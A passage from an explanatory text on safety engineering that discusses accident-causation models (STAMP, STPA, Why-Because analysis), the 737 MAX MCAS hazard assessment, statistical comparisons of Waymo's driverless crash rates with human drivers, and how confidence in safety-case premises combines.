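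Robert Sweginnis, a former instructor of Air Force accident investigators whom Ladkin also quotes, thinks that a focus on the events closest to an accident often comes from looking for someone to hold liable. He reports that many investigators would like to abolish the word "cause". Polish investigators now attach a disclaimer to their reports; the State Commission on Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Final Report, accident 2020/1515* (2021), for example, states that the commission does not apportion blame or liability. Such a disclaimer may protect the people involved, but investigators must still decide how far back to trace the causes.

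Tracing the causes of the crew's speed at Warsaw one step back leads to the manual. It recommended the extra 20 knots in windshear if the runway was long enough, but its tables gave no way to calculate how much more runway the extra speed would need, although they gave corrections for less important factors, such as ice on the aircraft. The crew still had warnings they could have acted on, including a cockpit display of the tailwind, and the investigators thought the crew could have abandoned the landing even after touchdown.

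The A320's braking logic relied on the assumption that an aircraft that has landed will soon have enough weight on both main landing gear legs. In a banked landing at high speed, that assumption was false for nine seconds. The safety argument had to address this case however well or badly the crew had flown, so a certifier does not need to divide responsibility between the crew and the braking logic.

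## Accidents in which no component failed

An accident much like the Warsaw overrun happened in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe several such accidents and ask which component failed in each.

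### The case against chains of events

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argued that most accident models are too narrow because they describe accidents as chains of events, usually failures. The natural remedies are then more reliable components and more backups, but these don't prevent accidents in which every component meets its specification.

One of her examples comes from a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, the catalyst was already in the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. It held the water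 at a low rate, as required, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

The fault here was in the requirements, and Leveson thinks this is typical of accidents involving software. The Mars Polar Lander is another case. When its legs unfolded, their sensors falsely signalled a landing. Engineers knew this happened, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

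Leveson's other main complaint is that chains of events leave out the organisation. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the chemical company Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had stopped refrigeration at the plant, postponed maintenance and cut staff. A worker then washed pipes without inserting a safety disk. Leveson argues that if he had inserted it, something else would have triggered an accident. This is itself a counterfactual claim, and a similar leak the year before gives it some support.

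Investigators also have to choose how to explain each link in a chain of events. In 1995, an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilot's haste, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard. She says that each fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may depend more on the investigators than on the accident.

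This is a good argument against looking for a single cause, but a weaker one against causal graphs in general. Several of the seven could pass the counterfactual test together, and a Why-Because graph could include them all. An engineer could also draw a fault tree in which the reactor's computer keeps the cooling water flowing at a low rate, but one who looks for broken parts is unlikely to think of that event.

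### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on how a system behaves. In the chemical plant, one constraint would be that enough cooling water must flow whenever the catalyst is in the reactor. An accident happens when the system's controls do not enforce a constraint.

A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It acts on a process model, which is its information about the state of what it controls, and it updates that model from feedback. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. For example, the Mars lander's software registered a landing that had not happened. In testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative, Leveson gives the example of managers who use workplace injury figures to judge the risk of a major industrial accident.

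In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene did react with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The operators added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

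Leveson then examines higher levels of the organisation. Managers had not trained the operators to start the plant, and inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. The evidence about the catalyst was sound but concerned an earlier version of the product, which is a problem a certifier would recognise.

### STPA applied to an automatic brake

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this model before an accident. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate it on Autobrake, a function that brakes an aircraft automatically after it lands or when the crew abandons a take-off.

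1. The analysts list the losses to prevent, such as deaths and damage to the aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. Two of the hazards are too little deceleration after landing and deceleration during take-off once the aircraft is going too fast to stop safely.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The crew can arm Autobrake, brake manually or switch off the unit that controls the brakes. Autobrake sends braking commands and receives signals such as wheel speed and weight on the wheels.
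3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for Autobrake |
|---|---|
| Not providing the command | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed Autobrake |
| Providing the command | Braking during a normal take-off |
| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins too long after touchdown |
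| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

4. They write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur, or how the brakes could fail to carry out a correct command.

Reversing an unsafe action gives a requirement. For example, Autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off. The requirement for prompt braking needs a time limit in seconds, which the handbook leaves as "TBD". STPA can show that designers need a limit, but they have to find the figure by other means.

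In one scenario for the first row of the table, the brake controller breaks down, which an ordinary fault tree would also include. In another, nothing breaks down, but the measured wheel speed briefly falls to zero while the anti-skid function is working, so Autobrake registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. The analysts treat the crew in the same way. For example, the pilots might leave a malfunctioning brake unit on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off.

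Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. This applies to the ways a command can be unsafe, but not to the contexts or the scenarios. A team could fill in every row for the A320's spoilers and still not think of a banked landing on a wet runway.

### The 737 MAX hazard assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) is high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. If a sensor reported a high angle of attack while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser (the horizontal part of the tail) to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS repeated it after five seconds if the reading was still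 high.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. According to the American accident investigators, in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, which is two steps below "catastrophic". The rating relied on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
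- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised, including the one for a runaway stabiliser.

FAA guidance allowed all of these. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing expected crews to respond correctly within three seconds, although the crews did not know that MCAS existed.

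The evidence came from simulator tests in which Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots noticed the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls and the falling nose. But Boeing did not simulate a cause of that movement, such as a false reading from the sensor. In a real aircraft, a false reading also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree.

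In the notation of causal networks, the tests showed how pilots respond to do(stabiliser moves), but the safety assessment required evidence of how they respond to a sensor fault that moves the stabiliser and sets off several alarms at once.

Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the finding that Boeing also raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far more than the original safety assessment specified. Accounts of the later tests conflict. The NTSB describes simulator tests up to the maximum movement and a re-evaluation that left the rating unchanged. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations.

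Three flights then tested the assumptions. On 28 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS several times before switching off the electric trim, which ThePrint reports took them several minutes and the help of a third pilot. They landed safely. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, the crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

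On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the other. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim, but the nose was already too low and they had to keep pulling back hard. The trim was apparently on again about half a minute before the crash, MCAS activated once more, and 157 people died. Boeing had assumed that crews would carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first activation, but none of the three crews did.

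The reasoning behind the rating was also circular. The hazard was only "major" if pilots responded well. According to the Indonesian report, quoted by AirInsight, that rating did not require Boeing to do a more rigorous failure analysis, which might have shown why pilots would not respond well.

A sensor did give false readings, so this is not a pure example of Leveson's argument. A fault tree that included MCAS could have shown that one bad sensor was enough to activate it. STPA might have helped with the pilots' response, since its handbook tells analysts not to assume that people will perform as expected. But the regulation already required an analysis of the warnings a crew would receive. The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly, they consider every alert the pilots might face.

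There were also organisational causes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* has section headings on Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light, a plan to "downplay" MCAS and fragmented oversight of it.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that, in many evaluations, STPA found every scenario that fault trees and failure-mode analysis found, and many more. (Failure-mode analysis examines the effects of each possible failure, one component at a time.) They also say that STPA cost much less. They give no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops, so a certifier should give this claim little weight.

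Leveson's 2026 paper describes one comparison in more detail, although it concerns a different method, HAZOP. In a HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry, a team considers deviations such as "no flow" at each point in a plant. Jamal and colleagues (2022) compared HAZOP with STPA on the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. The team had not identified a missing requirement to close a gas supply valve when another unit tripped, and a hydrogen fire later occurred partly because of this omission.

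An STPA team with similar experience then analysed the system from the information available before operation, without knowing about the fire. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, but it identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions.

This result is striking, but HAZOP was already known to have missed something in this system. If the two methods were equally good, and each independently found the causes of half of all incidents, STPA would still find the causes of half the incidents that HAZOP had missed. The comparison therefore shows that STPA can find what a competent HAZOP overlooks, but not that it finds more overall. A fairer test would also include incidents that an earlier STPA had missed. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also appears to be one of the study's authors.

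### Probabilities and stopping points

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, and argues that neither software nor people fail at random. This is a reasonable objection to giving "software fails" a rate in a fault tree. But certifiers often have to compare risks. For the A320's spoilers, analysts using STPA could identify both late deployment on the runway and deployment in flight as dangers, but could not determine which design would lead to fewer deaths. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they could lead to, which accounts for severity but not frequency.

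The method also has no rule for when to stop. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps. This should help, but it cannot guarantee a complete list of scenarios. Leveson criticises event chains because investigators choose where to stop, yet her own analysis of Moerdijk has the same problem. It goes back as far as the Dutch regulators' limited resources, but one could also ask who set their budget.

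A further objection is that STAMP does not require a counterfactual test of each cause. At Moerdijk, repeating the tests on the new catalyst would probably have prevented the explosion. It is much less clear that stricter inspections would have done so, but the analysis lists both the testing and the inspections as inadequate controls.

### The Glenbrook collision

Investigators can also apply the counterfactual test to organisational causes, as Ladkin (2005) did in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* for a collision near Sydney on 2 December 1999. A power failure had set two signals to "halt". A long-distance train, the Indian Pacific, passed the first with permission, moved slowly along the next 1.1 km of track and stopped at the second. The signaller, who did not know where the Indian Pacific was, then let a commuter train pass the first signal. The commuter train's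 driver believed the line was clear and accelerated to about 50 km/h. He did not see the Indian Pacific until it was about 100 metres ahead, and the collision killed some of his passengers.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins had explained the accident with a diagram of 19 causes. Some were specific, such as the signaller's mistake. Others were cultural, including pressure to run on time, rules too complicated to follow and a general blindness to risk. He traced these to sources such as the division of the state railway into separate organisations.

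Ladkin began with an explicit stopping rule, which admitted only facts about the people and equipment directly involved. This gave him 14 facts, which he connected using the counterfactual test. He then added the organisational causes and ended with 27 in total. He found Hopkins's arguments for the cultural causes compelling and kept all four, but he disagreed about some of the links:

- Hopkins thought that a train controller's concern with punctuality had contributed to the driver's belief that the line was clear. Ladkin removed this cause, because the signaller's message was enough to explain the belief.
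- Hopkins attributed the signaller's mistake only to standing conditions, such as the lack of a board showing where the trains were. If those had been sufficient, the signaller would have been making mistakes all the time. Something had to trigger this one, namely the driver's call.
- Hopkins linked the signal failure to blindness to risk. Ladkin linked it to the division of the railway, because the organisation that paid for signal maintenance was not the one that benefited from it.

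Ladkin compared the two diagrams on the 18 causes they shared. His had 27 links between them, Hopkins's had 24, and 20 links appeared in both. After he corrected what he saw as errors of judgement in Hopkins's diagram, 24 links matched, out of 28 in his and 27 in Hopkins's. He suggests that informal causal judgements might therefore be wrong 10–15% of the time, but warns against generalising from one accident.

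That figure measures disagreement with Ladkin, who took his facts from Hopkins's book, so neither the agreement nor the error rate is independent evidence. His link from the division of the railway to the signal failure is only a plausible suggestion, since he gives no evidence that signals failed more often afterwards. Still, the exercise answers part of Leveson's criticism, because it shows that a causal graph can include an organisation's culture. To apply the test, the investigator must also explain how that culture affected a particular decision, which matters when an authority has to choose a remedy.

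### Using the results in a safety case

For the hospital shuttle, STPA would be most useful for checking the hazard log. An analyst who considers what happens if the shuttle brakes for too long might well realize it could block the ambulance entrance. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe action matching no listed hazard may mean a hazard is missing. The firm could then add "the shuttle blocks an emergency route" to the log and require the shuttle to clear the entrance within a set time. The analysis would support a claim that the firm had looked systematically for hazards, but not that the log is complete or that blockages are rare. To estimate how often blockages occur, the firm would need operating data or a model with justified probabilities.

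A counterfactual analysis of an earlier accident could support the narrower claim that a particular change would have prevented it. The firm could also test its STPA by checking whether a team unaware of that accident would find its causes.

If the safety case assumes that a remote operator will move a stranded shuttle within a minute, the firm has to test that too. The test has to begin with a lost data connection, because that might stop the shuttle and cut off the operator's video at the same time. If the firm only stopped the shuttle on purpose and timed the operator's response, it would miss this case.

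## Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers

Crashes on the road can reveal dangers that a hazard analysis missed. Regulators and researchers usually judge whether automated vehicles crash too often by comparing them with human drivers.

The largest public record of driverless miles and crashes belongs to Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. The claim that its cars are safer than human drivers is a causal one. It means that there would have been more crashes if people had driven the same miles. Nobody can observe those crashes, so researchers estimate them from the miles that people did drive:

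expected crashes = sum over all areas of (Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Gansch and colleagues adjusted a detector's miss rate for the weather in the same way. The estimate is right only if human driving in each area resembles Waymo's in every other way that affects crashes.

### What has to match

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and car companies met in Washington to discuss how to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Some of them then wrote *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The table shows the main differences a study has to deal with and which way each one biases the result.

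| Difference | Effect on the automated cars if researchers ignore it |
|---|---|
| They avoid freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets | They look worse |
| They drive in busier or quieter parts of a city than most people | Worse if busier, better if quieter |
| They drive more at night, when crash rates are higher | They look worse |
| They avoid snow or storms | They look better |
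| They are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment | They look better |
| Their operators report minor bumps that people don't report | They look worse |
| They often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt | They look better on injuries |
| The human rate counts crashes, while theirs counts vehicles in crashes | They look worse |

The last difference, which is easy to overlook, is whether a rate counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A company's record includes every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so a comparable human rate must count each vehicle in a crash separately. An average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so a study that counts each crash only once makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they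 are.

Location can bias the result in either direction, even within one city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo employees, report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that an early driverless service in San Francisco kept to areas where people crashed less than the county average. After the commercial launch it moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to over 30% above the average. Comparing the service with the whole county would have made it look too safe at first and too dangerous later. It is therefore odd that the checklist requires researchers to address differences in reporting but only recommends addressing differences in where and when the cars drive.

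The checklist also recommends that researchers pose a specific question. "Is this system safer than human drivers?" is too broad, because it does not specify the type of crash, the location or which drivers to compare. Where the right method is unclear, the checklist recommends assumptions that make the automated system look less safe. *RAVE Checklist* has authors from Waymo and its former competitor Cruise, as well as from universities and insurers, so companies helped write the rules for judging their own systems. But most of its recommendations are ordinary good practice in epidemiology, and the one about assumptions works against the companies.

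Even a careful study can answer a narrower question than its readers have in mind. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about dividing crashes by miles, which is necessary but supports a stronger claim only if it reduces doubt about how the data relate to that claim.

### Waymo's study of 56.7 million miles

The most detailed published comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo employees wrote the paper, which appeared in a traffic-safety journal. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025.

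The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the American road-safety regulator, and the mileage data come from Waymo. To calculate the human crash rate, the researchers divided police-reported crashes by state estimates of miles driven. They restricted both to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drove most.

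A federal study estimated that about 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for this. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the true rate is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded one. The researchers did not correct the rates for crashes in which an airbag deployed or someone was seriously hurt, because they had no good estimate of how many of these go unreported.

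Waymo's cars were in significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less common than expected (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less common (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or only one vehicle were also significantly less common.

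Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of the 11 types of crash. The evidence is weaker for the rarer types, because the cars could have been somewhat worse than human drivers without the difference reaching significance.

### The record to June 2026

Waymo updates the comparison on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58. The table shows injury crashes by type.

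| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
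| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. That is the right choice for the causal question, because a driver can affect how often others crash into them. For example, a car that brakes abruptly may get hit from behind more often.

The result does not depend much on the correction for unreported crashes, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it. Empty cars reduce injuries per mile even if the software drives no better, but they cannot explain most of the reduction. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82% without any correction.

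Waymo still cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It addresses the difference in car age by citing a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for its vehicles than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore seem to account for little of the difference in claims.

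### An independent analysis

One objection to this research is that Waymo employees wrote most of it and had many choices to make about data and methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has since done its own study, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and famous names, they judged that 78% of the crashes were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

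That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%. These figures pool the human data from all the cities. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles, as the causal question requires, shrinks both reductions by only one or two percentage points.

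Teoh and colleagues admit that judging the reports was subjective, so they checked their judgements against signs of police involvement. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones, which they also counted, and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. The opposite seems more likely, since these percentages work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, and the researchers counted only 159. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every one with police involvement would reduce Waymo's 68% to about 59%. That adjustment is probably too harsh, because police may attend a trivial collision when nobody is at the wheel.

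Waymo and the IIHS agree on the reduction in injury crashes, but not on how often human drivers have them. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 human injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS's is 1.49. The gap is largest in San Francisco, where the rates are 6.71 and 1.27. The IIHS used uncorrected police reports and included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo also counted more of its own crashes, including any in which someone alleged an injury. The least favourable comparison, between Waymo's higher count of its own crashes and the IIHS's lower rate for humans, still gives a reduction of about 55%, so it is much more certain that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than how many fewer they have.

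The institute's study is not fully independent, because it took the mileage from Waymo. But overstated mileage could account for the entire 82% reduction only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports, which is hard to believe of a public taxi service.

The larger gap is that other companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, a method that covers every company that files reports but cannot show how often any company's cars crash. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

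### Which human driver?

The human crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for estimating how Waymo changes the number of crashes in a city, but a lenient one for judging whether a vehicle meets the UN standard of a competent and careful driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below that of humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), from Virginia Tech, also lists choosing an appropriate human for comparison as one of the difficulties with "safer than a human".

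Waymo uses a stricter model in its own tests, a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. It says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found about the same crash rate. However, Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, and the comparison covered crashes of every severity. If the human drivers reported a smaller share of their minor crashes than Waymo did, the study underestimated Waymo's relative safety.

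### How many miles for a claim about deaths?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the failure-free rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. Google's cars had driven about 1.9 million miles at the time, so this seemed out of reach.

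Waymo was less than four million miles short of that figure in June 2026. It was driving several million miles a week, so it must have passed the figure soon afterwards. But this does not settle the matter, for two reasons.

Scanlon and his Waymo colleagues point out that RAND's calculation used the wrong unit. It counted people killed, whereas a company's record counts its vehicles' involvements in fatal crashes. The institute's data contain 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, the required failure-free distance falls to about 136 million miles.

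That rule also requires a record with no fatal crashes, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024, but even at the human rate of fatal crashes, the chance of finding none was about one in three. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths and says it has too few miles for a significant result. It counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, apart from any for which it had not yet obtained a police report.

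At the institute's rate for human drivers, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%, of seeing at most one 1.7%, and of seeing at most three 15%, so three crashes would be only weak evidence of an improvement. The expected six may also be too high, because nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of those involving human drivers. People driving on such slow streets might have had fewer than six fatal crashes.

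Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles that a very large reduction in deaths could show up in the data, but a moderate one could easily go undetected. If the cars were involved in half as many fatal crashes as human drivers, they would have to drive more than a billion miles to have a good chance of showing the difference.

The RAVE checklist advises caution in inferring the effect on deaths from the much larger number of injury crashes, because severe crashes have partly different causes. An 80% reduction in minor crashes therefore does not imply an 80% reduction in deadly ones. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would prevent many of the crashes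 that people have, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would have.

In 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise later took its driverless cars off the road. An event like this barely changes an average crash rate, but a certifier would want to know whether the safety case had considered it.

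### Software that changes during the count

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) objected that Google and Tesla kept updating their software, so the newest version had not driven all the miles the companies claimed. The objection still applies. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and about four-fifths of its total does date from after January 2025. It adds that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool different versions of the system, and even systems from different manufacturers.

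Pooling data across releases is reasonable for estimating the effect of a technology over several years, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose that one version had driven 10 million of the 271 million miles and had injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have had about 38 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

Scanlon and his colleagues acknowledge that an all-time total may not describe the current version, and they discuss alternatives such as a count for each version or a rolling window of recent miles. They also warn that researchers who choose the window after seeing the data can pick one that makes the results look better.

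A rolling window would quickly detect a rise in ordinary injuries. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the cars were driving almost four million miles a week that spring. That would mean two or three injury crashes a week at Waymo's usual rate and about 15 at the human rate. A release that was only as safe as a human driver would therefore stand out within a week or two of crash reports, but a rise in deaths could take years to detect.

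### New cities

Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the places they studied. Their estimated crash rate for Austin was 3% above the human rate, but it was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes. Across Waymo's five cities, the reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

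This makes a similar result in the next warm city more likely. But Waymo chose the cities and the order in which it entered them, and none has much snow. The comparisons also exclude freeways, and according to analysts cited by Quartz, the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance. Reweighting human crash rates cannot predict how the cars would behave in conditions they have never driven in.

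### A good record and the next release

Waymo says that it uses its safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough before it goes on the road, and then checks that decision against crash data. It does not offer its crash record as proof that its cars are safe enough. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described such results as an indicator of growing confidence to use alongside other methods.

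A certifier who has to approve the next version can rely on the old record only as far as there is reason to believe that the new version is no worse, as in the conservative Bayesian treatment of software updates. That reason has to come from knowing what changed and from testing the new version. The record gives some support to Waymo's process for approving releases, because a process that often let dangerous software through would probably have led to more injuries by now. That support weakens if the company changes the process or releases software for roads and weather that the process has not dealt with.

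The firm behind the hospital shuttle has no such record. Even against Waymo's benchmark for human drivers of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the firm would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its shuttles do better. Two shuttles driving 100 miles a day each would take 11 years to cover that distance. The comparison would also miss the danger at the ambulance entrance, because crash counts don't include a patient who dies while a stationary shuttle blocks the way.

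## Combining evidence into confidence in a safety claim

Even a simple vehicle's safety case rests on dozens of items, each open to some doubt, and the certifier has to reach a single decision. Suppose that an argument needs 20 premises to be true and an assessor is 99% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So nearly one such argument in five would contain a false premise. This does not mean that one system in five would be unsafe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is flawed, but the certifier can judge the system only by the argument.

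The figure is also hard to interpret because premises are rarely independent. If one incompetent test team would make all 20 false together, the probability that they are all true could be as high as 99%. If no two premises can be false at once, the probability is 100% minus the sum of the doubts, or 80%. The true figure must lie between these limits, but locating it requires knowing what the premises have in common.

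*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this arithmetic to part of an argument that an AI model would not make cyberattacks more dangerous. That part has only seven components, but the assessor would have to be about 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole. Multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts give almost the same answer. The paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence without it. Under either method, an engineer who writes down a hidden assumption adds a premise and so lowers the calculated confidence, although the argument is no weaker than before.

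### A belief network for two hazards

Many proposals for a better calculation use Bayesian networks, often called belief networks in this context. The variables are now claims in the argument instead of events in the machine.

Take a small argument that two of the shuttle's hazards are under control. The doors cannot open while the shuttle is moving, according to a proof about the door controller. The brakes fail rarely enough, according to a fault tree and some tests. Both claims rely on the firm's description of how the hospital will use and maintain the shuttle. Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident in this description. If it is right, each claim is true with probability 0.98, and if it is wrong, with probability 0.5. Each claim then has an overall probability of 0.932, and:

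P(both true) = 0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.889

Multiplying 0.932 by itself gives 0.869, which is slightly too low because the claims tend to be true together. The error matters more if an argument needs only one of its claims to be true, as with Sizewell B's two protection systems.

A network also shows how learning that one claim is false changes confidence in another, which a list of separate scores would not show. If the certifier discovers that the claim about the brakes is false, the description of how the hospital uses the shuttle is probably wrong, and confidence in the claim about the doors falls from 93% to 63%.

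The drawback is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A claim with ten yes-or-no subclaims needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination, unless the analyst replaces the table with a formula. Some of the probabilities are also very hard to justify. Nobody has data on how often the doors would be safe if the firm had misunderstood how the hospital uses its shuttle, so the 0.5 above is a guess.

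### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

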